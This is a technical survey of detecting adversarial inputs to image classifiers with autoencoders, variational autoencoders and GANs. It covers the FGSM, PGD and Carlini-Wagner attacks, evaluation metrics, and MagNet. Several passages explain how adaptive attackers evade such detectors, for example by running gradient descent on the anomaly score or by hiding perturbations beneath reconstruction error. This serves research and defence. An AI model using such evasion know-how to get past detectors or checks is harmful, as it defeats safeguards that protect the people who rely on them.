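# Detecting adversarial inputs with autoencoders, variational autoencoders and GANs when labelled data is scarce

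## Adversarial inputs, anomaly detection and three kinds of data scarcity

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised a photograph of a panda but labelled an altered copy that looks the same as a gibbon. No pixel value differed between the two by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

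The problem is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 1988 paper and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to produce adversarial inputs, and one showed that it worked on deep image classifiers. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks broke a large number of them.

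One family of defences leaves the vulnerable model (the target model) unchanged and adds a detector that flags suspicious inputs. Some of these detectors treat adversarial inputs as anomalies and use a generative model, which learns to reproduce the kind of data it was trained on. An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds it from that code; a variational autoencoder does the same but represents the code as a probability distribution; a generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce data that a second network cannot distinguish from real data. The generative model is trained on clean (untampered) inputs, and the detector flags any input that the model reproduces badly or assigns a low probability. The main appeal of this approach is that it needs no examples of attacks. Interest in using it for image classifiers goes back to 2017 and a defence called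 MagNet.

### The attacker's problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

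Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for its loss, a number that training reduces and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the L-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker may therefore change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.

The budget also depends on the norm used to measure the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used L-infinity as well as L0, which counts the altered pixels, and L2, the Euclidean distance between the two images. They acknowledged that none of the three perfectly matches human perception. A sensible budget depends on the data too. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1. They could justify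 this because an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or paper, and people still read the altered digits easily, whereas changes that large would be obvious in a photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes matter because neural networks behave largely linearly. Take a single unit that multiplies $n$ input values by $n$ weights and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and the attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

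Three attacks serve as the standard tests, and their names recur throughout the literature on detection.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step: it moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, giving $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it drove a simple MNIST classifier to an error rate of 99.9%.
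- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and after each one moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) states it as minimising the distance $D(x, x+\delta)$ subject to $C(x+\delta) = t$, where $C$ is the classifier's answer and $t$ the class that the attacker wants.

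FGSM is quick and fairly crude. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be if it uses only gradients. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with none much higher than the rest. This evidence is experimental, so rarer inputs with much higher losses may still exist. The Carlini-Wagner attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried.

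The choice of attack affects how much perturbation a detector has to work with. PGD can use the whole perturbation budget, while a basic Carlini-Wagner attack perturbs the input only enough to change the label, which leaves a smaller perturbation to detect. Carlini and Wagner also proposed high-confidence versions, which push the input further past the point where the label changes and more often fool other models too.

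An alternative to detection is to train a model that resists attack. Mądry and colleagues did this by training on PGD examples with their correct labels. Against their strongest attacks, the resulting networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Vassilev and colleagues still count this adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, though it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Detection is appealing, even if it protects less well, because a detector can work alongside an already trained model.

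### Learning from attacks or from clean inputs

There are two broad ways to build a detector. A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of clean and adversarial inputs. An anomaly detector is trained only on clean inputs. It scores how unusual each new input is and flags those with scores beyond a threshold.

Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) surveyed both in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*. Supervised detectors usually do better on the attacks they were trained on. One detector in the survey learns to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones using a classifier's activations, the numbers that the network computes in its inner layers. It reached high accuracy and also worked on attacks that were similar to the training attack or weaker. But an attacker has no reason to keep to such attacks, and Bulusu and colleagues warn that supervised detectors may overfit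 to the anomalies in their training set and do badly on others.

An anomaly detector has no particular attack to overfit to. In principle it can flag an attack that nobody has invented yet, provided that the attack makes the input look unlike clean data. The price, according to the same survey, is lower accuracy in many cases and a high sensitivity to noise and corrupted data. (Terminology is a nuisance here. Bulusu and colleagues call training on clean data alone "unsupervised", while others say "one-class" or even "semi-supervised". The survey keeps "semi-supervised" for detectors that also learn from an unlabelled mixture of normal and anomalous inputs, and in 2020 it could find no such detector for adversarial inputs.)

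Anomaly detection depends on adversarial inputs looking unlike clean data, and published accounts differ on whether they do. Researchers often picture natural images as lying on a manifold, a thin, curved region within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mentions, as one explanation of adversarial inputs, that the perturbation pushes an image off this manifold. Several detectors assume this. But Bulusu and colleagues, who describe those detectors, also write that an adversarial input stays on the manifold because the change must be invisible.

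If the first view is right, a good enough model of clean images can detect adversarial ones as anomalies. If the second is right, the image alone is not enough, and a detector has to use something else, such as a mismatch between the image's appearance and the target model's output. Probably neither view holds for every attack. Adversarial inputs also differ from ordinary anomalies because someone designs them to attack a particular model and to pass for normal. A photograph of a dog sent to a chest X-ray classifier, by contrast, is anomalous whichever classifier receives it.

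### Three shortages that go by one name

Data can be scarce in at least three different ways, and a method that copes with one shortage may be useless against another. Papers in this area treat these shortages as a single condition, which they call "scarce labels" or "limited data".

Network security is the clearest example of a shortage of labelled attacks. Bulusu and colleagues note that an operator usually has plenty of labelled normal traffic and no labels for intrusions. With image classifiers, anyone who holds the target model can run PGD to make as many labelled attacks as they like, but they lack examples of the attacks that will really come. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed images it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Among 4,600 such images, researchers found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked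 or blurred the pictures without solving any optimisation problem, so training a supervised detector on PGD examples would have done little to prepare it for them.

**Class labels** are the labels of the original task, such as which digit, animal or disease an image shows. A detector that needs no examples of attacks can still need class labels. One method in the survey by Bulusu and colleagues uses clean training data to fit a separate statistical model to the activations for each class, then flags an input whose activations are improbable for the class that the classifier assigned. Someone who has downloaded a trained classifier and has only unlabelled images cannot use this method as described. They could label the images with the classifier, but those labels would include its mistakes. A plain autoencoder doesn't need class labels, because it is trained only to reproduce its input images.

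**Clean inputs of any kind** may be scarce. A hospital may have only a few hundred scans from a new machine, with or without diagnoses attached. This is a problem for generative models. Bulusu and colleagues judge that methods based on estimating probability densities perform very poorly on small datasets, because the estimates are unreliable. The few clean inputs must also be divided between training the detector and a held-out calibration set used to fix its threshold.

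A one-class detector can be trained without labelled attacks. It can also be trained without class labels, but only if its score is not computed separately for each class. One-class training does not ease a shortage of clean inputs, and arguably makes it worse, because the detector has nothing else to learn from. If some attacks have slipped into the training data, the detector may learn to treat them as normal.

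Even the first saving is limited, because without attacks a developer can measure how often a detector wrongly flags honest users' inputs but not how often it catches attacks. Bulusu and colleagues add that anomalous examples, where they exist, help in choosing a better threshold. A research team has used labelled attacks, whatever it calls its method, if it chooses its threshold or network design based on results on PGD attacks.

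### What the attacker knows

NIST's taxonomy supplies the usual vocabulary. NIST (2026) released the draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, AI systems that carry out tasks through tools and software, and still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last final edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, distinguishes three levels of knowledge:

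- In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data.
- In a black-box attack the attacker knows next to nothing and can at most send inputs and read the answers.
- Grey-box attacks cover the ground between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

Restricting an attacker to black-box access gives a model limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to create adversarial inputs, and send those to the real target, because adversarial inputs often transfer between models. Carlini and Wagner gave this as their reason for assuming full access.

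The three levels do not specify whether the attacker knows about a detector protecting the model. An unaware attacker targets only the model, while an adaptive attacker looks for an input that fools the model and also gets past the detector. If $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ its threshold, the adaptive attacker adds the condition $s(x+\delta) \le \tau$ to the problem above.

Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box, while Bulusu and colleagues use both "grey-box" and "black-box" for attackers who are unaware of the defence. A claim of robustness to grey-box attacks can therefore mean different things in different papers, and it is safer to ask whether the attacker took the detector into account. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long record of defences that looked good against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. A detection rate measured on unaware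 attackers is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the detector would achieve against an attacker trying to evade it.

### Scores, thresholds and the rarity of attacks

A detector gives each input a single score and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The threshold is usually set so that the detector flags a chosen share of the clean inputs in the calibration set, such as 1%. That share is the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that score above the same threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a detector can catch 95% of attacks by flagging almost every input, so a detection rate is informative only alongside its false-alarm rate.

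To avoid choosing a threshold, many papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it can be very misleading about how well they work in practice. Suppose every attack scores higher than 95% of clean inputs and lower than the remaining 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the threshold lies above all the attacks, so the detector catches none of them. It catches all of them if the allowed false-alarm rate is slightly above 5%.

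Neither AUROC nor the two rates depend on how common attacks are, and in practice they may be very rare. Take a service that receives a million inputs, 100 of them adversarial, and a detector with a 90% detection rate at 1% false alarms:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All inputs | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

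Of some 10,000 alerts, 90 are real, or fewer than one in a hundred. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, the detection rate is $D$ and the false-alarm rate is $F$, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

With attacks this rare, the share of alerts that are real depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate $F$. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only ten real alerts. For half the alerts to be real at 90% detection, $F$ would have to fall to about one in 11,000 clean inputs, which is too low to measure with a few hundred clean examples. Vassilev and colleagues say that anomaly detection in cybersecurity also needs very low rates of both kinds of error.

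Placing the detector where attacks are less rare helps a good deal. In the phishing case, 100 of the 4,600 uncertain images were adversarial. Applied only to those 4,600 images, the same detector would raise 90 real alerts and 45 false ones. That assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, which is optimistic because images that are hard for one model to classify are likely to be anomalous under another.

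## What deep anomaly detection achieves on ordinary anomalies

Deep anomaly detection does best on anomalies that nobody designed, such as a scratch on a factory part. Results on factory defects are now close to perfect, which is a reason to try the same detectors on attacks. But results on varied photographs and medical measurements are weaker, even with plenty of normal training data, for reasons that also matter for adversarial inputs.

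### Reproducing an input or measuring its features

Generative detectors score an input by how badly a model reproduces it or how improbable it is. For an autoencoder with encoder $g$ and decoder $h$, the score is the reconstruction error $\|x-h(g(x))\|^2$, where $g(x)$ is the short latent code. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives a simple example in which an autoencoder trained on 60,000 MNIST digits is tested on 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe, and the shoe has the largest error.

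Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features, the numbers a network computes from it, lie from those of normal inputs. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) preferred this approach in *Deep One-Class Classification* because autoencoders learn to compress data, not to find anomalies. An autoencoder copies everything, anomalies included, if its latent code is too long, and reconstructs even normal inputs poorly if the code is too short. The right length is hard to find without anomalies to test on.

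Their method, Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), trains a network $\phi$ to map normal inputs into a small sphere. Its simpler version pulls them towards a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_{W}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|_F^2 .$$

The second term keeps the network's weights $W$ small. After training, the anomaly score is the squared distance $\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$. The network could make every distance zero by mapping every input to $c$. To prevent this, Ruff and colleagues start from the encoder of a trained autoencoder, fix $c$ at its average output before the sphere training begins, and leave out the constant (bias) terms that would make such a mapping easy. Even without this collapse, the sphere can fit the normal data poorly. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) found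 large empty regions inside it, where an anomaly could still score as normal.

PatchCore, from Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, does not train a network on the normal images at all. It takes a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and stores the features of small patches of each normal image in a memory bank $M$. A new image with patch features $P(x)$ gets the score

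$$s^*(x)=\max_{p\in P(x)}\;\min_{m\in M}\|p-m\|_2 .$$

PatchCore measures the distance from each patch of the image to its nearest stored patch and takes the largest distance as the image's score. It then adjusts the score according to how isolated the stored patch that gave this distance is. One strange patch is enough to flag the image, so the method suits defects such as a small scratch on an otherwise good part. The memory gets large. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports about 200,000 vectors for 200 to 300 images. But much of the memory is redundant, and Roth and colleagues lost almost no accuracy when they kept only a well-spread 1% of the vectors.

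### Near-perfect scores on factory defects

The standard test is MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 images of 15 products and materials. *Multi-AD* (2026) lists 73 types of defect in it, including scratches, cracks and missing parts. Each product or material has its own training set of normal images, so "ample" data here means a few hundred images of one product or material. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) gives a range from 60 images for toothbrushes to 391 for hazelnuts.

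PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.1% in 2021, and 99.6% with several networks combined. At the best threshold it misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images. But finding that threshold required labelled defects, which a new production line would not have.

By then, pixel-based generative models were less accurate than PatchCore. Roth and colleagues report that an older autoencoder located defective pixels with an AUROC of 87%, compared with 98.1% for PatchCore. On a dataset of magnetic tiles, the GAN-based detector GANomaly scored 76.6% and PatchCore 97.9%.

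Reconstruction methods have since caught up by rebuilding features instead of pixels. Dinomaly2, from Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, passes an image through a large pretrained network and trains a decoder to rebuild that network's features. Training randomly switches off part of the signal, so the decoder learns to restore normal features from damaged ones. One model covers all 15 categories and reaches 99.9%. The reconstruction method in *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reached 99.0% in the same single-model setting.

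| Year | Detector | What it compares | Models | AUROC on MVTec AD (whole images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (history) | SPADE, as reported by Roth and colleagues | Pretrained features with a memory | One per category | 85.5% |
| 2021 (history) | PatchCore, Roth and colleagues | Pretrained patch features with a memory | One per category | 99.1% |
| 2025 | Dinomaly2, Guo and colleagues | Pretrained features with their reconstruction | One for all | 99.9% |
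| 2026 | *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* | Input with its reconstruction | One for all | 99.0% |

Detecting anomalies is harder when one model must cover every category. *A Feature Shuffling and Restoration Strategy for Universal Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that PatchCore loses 2.7 points in this setting. Real-IAD, which shows 30 kinds of product from five angles, is also a harder benchmark, and Dinomaly2 scores 92.1% on it.

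### Weaker results on unfamiliar objects and medical data

The usual CIFAR-10 test treats one of the ten classes as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Trained on 5,000 images of the normal class, Deep SVDD averaged an AUROC of about 65% and a convolutional autoencoder about 59%. Eight years later, an improved autoencoder in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) reached 71.7%.

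Better features improve detection far more than better reconstruction does. *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (2020) reported 92.5% with contrastive features, which come from training a network to treat altered copies of one image as alike. *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data* (2021) reported 93.8% without learning its features from the normal class. Both results predate the 2026 autoencoder but are some 20 points higher.

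Success at detecting factory defects does not always carry over to unfamiliar objects, so we should not assume that it carries over to adversarial inputs. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) reports that Dinomaly, the predecessor of Dinomaly2, came second on the factory defects in MVTec AD but fell considerably behind the paper's proposed method on the unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-10.

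Oyedotun and Aouada (2022), in *A Closer Look at Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested several autoencoders on tables of medical measurements. On a cardiac dataset where about a third of the test cases were anomalies, a plain autoencoder caught 82% of the anomalies, and 76% of its alerts were real. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly 14% of normal cases. At that rate, if only one patient in a thousand were anomalous, about one alert in 170 would be real.

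### Why an autoencoder can reconstruct what it never trained on

Training an autoencoder makes its reconstruction error small on normal data but does nothing to make the error large on other data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from the normal data.

Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear autoencoder with a code of $d$ numbers. Once fully trained on data centred at zero, it projects every input onto the $d$-dimensional plane that best fits the normal data. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning that plane, so that $V^{T}V=I$. The reconstruction of an input $a$, written as a row, is $aVV^{T}$. For any point on the plane, $a=cV^{T}$, this gives

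$$aVV^{T}=cV^{T}VV^{T}=cV^{T}=a .$$

The error is exactly zero however large $c$ is, so an anomaly can lie arbitrarily far from all the normal data and still get a perfect score.

Modern autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLUs, units that are either off or linear. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units stop switching on and off, so the network can behave like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes also found low reconstruction errors in the gaps between clusters of normal data, where the network blends one kind of input into another.

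They then tested an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. Searching the code space, they found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The image was easier to reconstruct because the decoder had produced it, but the detector would still have rated it more normal than every genuine digit. Whether the problem appeared depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, so a developer with only normal data cannot tell whether a given autoencoder has it.

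Yamaç and colleagues measured the same weakness on real images. They again trained on 4, 5 and 7, using a longer code and a second, smaller autoencoder that worked on the codes of the first. One score was the error in the final image; the other was how much the second autoencoder changed the code. They set the two thresholds so that the scores together flagged about 5% of held-out normal digits. Averaged over 12 runs, the detection rates were:

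| Digit absent from training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by image error | 95% | 12% | 97% | 83% | 58% | 88% | 10% |
| Flagged by either score | 96% | 60% | 98% | 84% | 64% | 88% | 13% |

An autoencoder that can reconstruct 4s and 7s can evidently reconstruct most 1s and 9s as well. Checking the latent code allowed the detector to catch about half of the 1s but hardly any 9s. Across all seven unfamiliar digits, the study's versions of the model had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.93, but a user could not tell from such a figure that the detector misses nearly every 9.

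Anomalies can even be easier to reconstruct than normal data. In another experiment, Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. It reconstructed the blurred images more accurately because it was poor at reproducing fine detail, and blurred images contain little of it. Its AUROC on blur averaged 0.13, far worse than guessing. On images with added random noise, however, the same model scored 0.998 and a plain autoencoder scored 1.000.

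Guo and colleagues call the general problem over-generalisation, and argue that it gets worse as the normal data become more varied. Yamaç and colleagues propose one remedy: training the autoencoder to move its output away from deliberately damaged copies of normal images. This raised the average AUROC over blur, rain, noise and underwater images from 0.50 to 0.93. But their theoretical guarantee covers only the kinds of damage used in training.

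### How adversarial inputs differ

**They are close to a clean input.** Let $f$ be an autoencoder and $r(x)=\|x-f(x)\|$ its error. If changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most $K$ times as much, the triangle inequality gives

$$r(x+\delta)\le r(x)+(1+K)\|\delta\| .$$

With a modest $K$, a tiny perturbation can raise the error only slightly, and the detector has to distinguish that rise from the normal variation between clean images. A missing screw or an unfamiliar animal changes the image more, so it can raise the error further. With a large $K$, a tiny perturbation may raise the error sharply, but an attacker who targets the detector can also use small changes to lower it.

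**An optimiser chooses adversarial inputs.** A factory's defects arise without regard to the detector, so the average detection rate over a good sample of them is a fair forecast. An attacker can search for the inputs the detector handles worst, the equivalent of the 9s. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) describes a detector that limits how fast its score can change with the input, which guarantees a minimum AUROC for each perturbation budget. On MNIST that minimum falls from 95.5% with no attack to 57.5% at an L2 norm of 72/255, or about 0.28. A real attack may do less damage than this worst case, but the budget is also tiny. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.25, as Goodfellow and colleagues allowed, gives an L2 norm of 7.

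**Adversarial inputs have normal content.** The panda image that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon still shows a panda. Detectors of unfamiliar objects look for abnormal content, and contrastive training teaches their networks to disregard small pixel changes. This helps on CIFAR-10 but hurts detection when such a change is the anomaly.

Ruff and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons. They trained Deep SVDD on 780 clean images of stop signs and tested it on 270 more, plus 20 adversarial images from an attack that did not take the detector into account. The AUROC was 80.3%, against an average of about 95% for the same method on unfamiliar MNIST digits. A convolutional autoencoder scored 79.1%, which is not a meaningful difference given the variation between runs. AnoGAN, a GAN-based detector, failed to train on so few images. Some of the clean signs with the highest anomaly scores were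 badly cropped or seen from odd angles. The figures are rough because the test included only 20 adversarial images, but they are far below those on MVTec AD.

The factory results should carry over best to attacks that look like factory defects. A sticker on part of a sign, seen by a fixed camera with a few hundred clean images on file, is close to the problem that PatchCore solves. The near-perfect scores on random noise suggest that detectors may also catch crude attacks with a large perturbation budget, at least where clean images are sharp and consistent. There is much less reason to expect them to catch small perturbations of varied photographs, where pixel-based detectors struggle to notice even a different kind of object. A high AUROC on MVTec AD is no evidence that a detector can withstand an attacker who runs gradient descent on the anomaly score, because the defects in that dataset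 were not designed to keep the score low.

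## Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An early use of autoencoders in this field was to repair adversarial inputs. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. It worked well against attacks designed against the classifier. But an attacker who treated the autoencoder and classifier as a single network could fool the pair with smaller changes than were needed to fool the classifier alone. Training the autoencoder also required adversarial digits.

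The MagNet defence (Meng and Chen, 2017) learns from clean images only, so it needs no adversarial examples for training, and it leaves the target model unchanged.

### How MagNet works

MagNet's design assumes that natural images lie on a low-dimensional manifold. A classifier may fail on an image far from the manifold because it has to assign a class even when none fits, or on an image close to the manifold because it generalises badly just outside its training data. MagNet is designed to reject the distant images and repair the close ones.

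Write $A(x)$ for the copy that the autoencoder makes of an image $x$. Training minimises the average squared error over $n$ clean images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-A(x_i)\|_2^2 .$$

The score of a new image is its reconstruction error,

$$E_p(x)=\|x-A(x)\|_p ,$$

with $p=1$ or $p=2$. The L1 norm ($p=1$) adds up the absolute differences over all pixels, while L2 gives more weight to large differences. Meng and Chen found that one detector of each kind was enough to cover both faint, widespread changes and strong, local ones.

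As usual, the threshold is chosen to meet a target false-alarm rate. On MNIST, the target was 0.1% for each detector and the calibration set held 5,000 digits, so the five or so highest-scoring digits determined the threshold.

A further test brings in the target model. Let $P=F(x)$ be the probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes for the input, and $Q=F(A(x))$ the probabilities for the copy. MagNet measures how far apart they are by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

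$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

$$D(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. MagNet flags the input when the divergence exceeds a threshold, set as before.

Neural classifiers are often almost certain of their answers, which hides differences between $P$ and $Q$. A classifier computes a raw score $l_i$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. MagNet first divides them by a temperature $T$ greater than 1:

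$$F_i=\frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}} .$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the winning class's logit is higher by 10 on the input and by 6 on the reconstruction. With $T=1$, its probabilities are 99.995% and 99.75%, and the divergence is 0.0008. With $T=10$, they are 73% and 65%, and the divergence is 0.0043, more than five times as large. In Meng and Chen's tests, a low temperature worked better on attacks that only just changed the label, and a high one worked better on attacks that produced confident wrong answers.

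If an image passes every test, MagNet gives the classifier the copy $A(x)$ instead of the original. Meng and Chen call this step the reformer. It should remove small perturbations that the detectors missed.

The MNIST version used two reconstruction-error detectors and the reformer, but not the divergence test. The CIFAR-10 version used one reconstruction-error detector, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and two divergence detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40 and a target rate of 1% each. Because any one detector can reject an image, their combined false-alarm rate could reach 2.5%.

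### What MagNet achieved, and with how much data

Meng and Chen trained on 55,000 clean MNIST digits and 45,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs, and kept another 5,000 of each for calibration. MagNet needed no attack data and no class labels beyond those used to train the classifier, but it used every training image in both datasets. The autoencoders were tiny. The CIFAR-10 one had fewer than 300 weights and might have learned as much from fewer photographs, but Meng and Chen did not test this. It is harder to set the threshold with fewer images, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to only half an image in a calibration set of 500.

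They then tested MagNet against ten attacks, assuming the attacker knew everything about the classifier and nothing about MagNet. The table gives the results for six of them. "Iterative" means repeated small FGSM steps, and DeepFool looks for the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. An attack counts as stopped if MagNet flagged the image or the classifier labelled it correctly after MagNet reformed it.

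| Attack | MNIST: correct without defence | MNIST: stopped by MagNet | CIFAR-10: correct without defence | CIFAR-10: stopped by MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, smaller budget | 96.8% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Iterative, L2, smaller budget | 86.7% | 99.2% | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
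| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

On MNIST, MagNet stopped more than 99% of the adversarial inputs from nine of the ten attacks. Six of those attacks were weak, however, and left the undefended classifier at least 72% accurate. The FGSM attacks used perturbation budgets of 0.005 and 0.01, while Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25 on the same dataset. The Carlini-Wagner results are more impressive because those attacks fooled the undefended classifier every time.

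The defence barely reduced accuracy on clean MNIST digits, from 99.4% to 99.1%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. Meng and Chen call that reduction small, but it means about 40% more mistakes on clean images.

MagNet failed against an attacker who knew its parameters. When Meng and Chen switched off the detectors and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the reformer and classifier together, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to zero. They then trained eight different autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. Accuracy recovered to about 81%, roughly what we would expect if the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight and the classifier is otherwise about 92% accurate. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated MagNet without knowing its parameters.

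Attackers can also evade detection by raising the reconstruction error. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) shows that imperceptible changes to AI-generated images can raise their error, causing detectors that use low error as a sign of AI generation to classify them as real.

Independent tests confirm that MagNet works far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 when attackers do not know about the defence. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built MagNet's detectors from the published description and tested them without the reformer. The detectors caught 96% of the attacks that fooled the classifier on MNIST, with a false-alarm rate of 0.40%, but only 50% on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 1.28%.

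### The noise floor

Reconstruction error alone can miss nearly all weak FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tested MagNet's L1 error detectors without the divergence test. At a false-alarm rate of 0.77%, the detectors caught 0.72% of FGSM attacks with a budget of 8/255, 3.11% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255. At the smallest budget, they flagged attacked images no more often than clean ones.

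One reason is that an autoencoder never copies a clean image exactly, and a small perturbation can disappear beneath the error that is already there. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Suppose the copy is typically off by 0.02 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That looks like an excellent copy, but the L2 error over the whole image is

$$0.02\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.11 .$$

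Carlini and Wagner needed a perturbation with an average L2 norm of only 0.30 to make an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier give a wrong answer of their choice. Assume that the autoencoder erases this perturbation completely, so that all of it shows up in the difference between input and copy. Assume too that the perturbation is orthogonal to the existing error, as two unrelated patterns of pixel changes nearly are. The lengths then combine by Pythagoras's theorem:

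$$\sqrt{1.11^2+0.30^2}\approx 1.15 .$$

The score rises by less than 4%. Variation between clean images can easily hide this, since a photograph of grass, for example, is harder to reconstruct than one of a clear sky. If errors on clean images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a quarter of the mean, a threshold that flags 0.5% of these images is about 1.82. Adding the perturbation to every image would raise the share flagged from 0.5% to about 0.6%.

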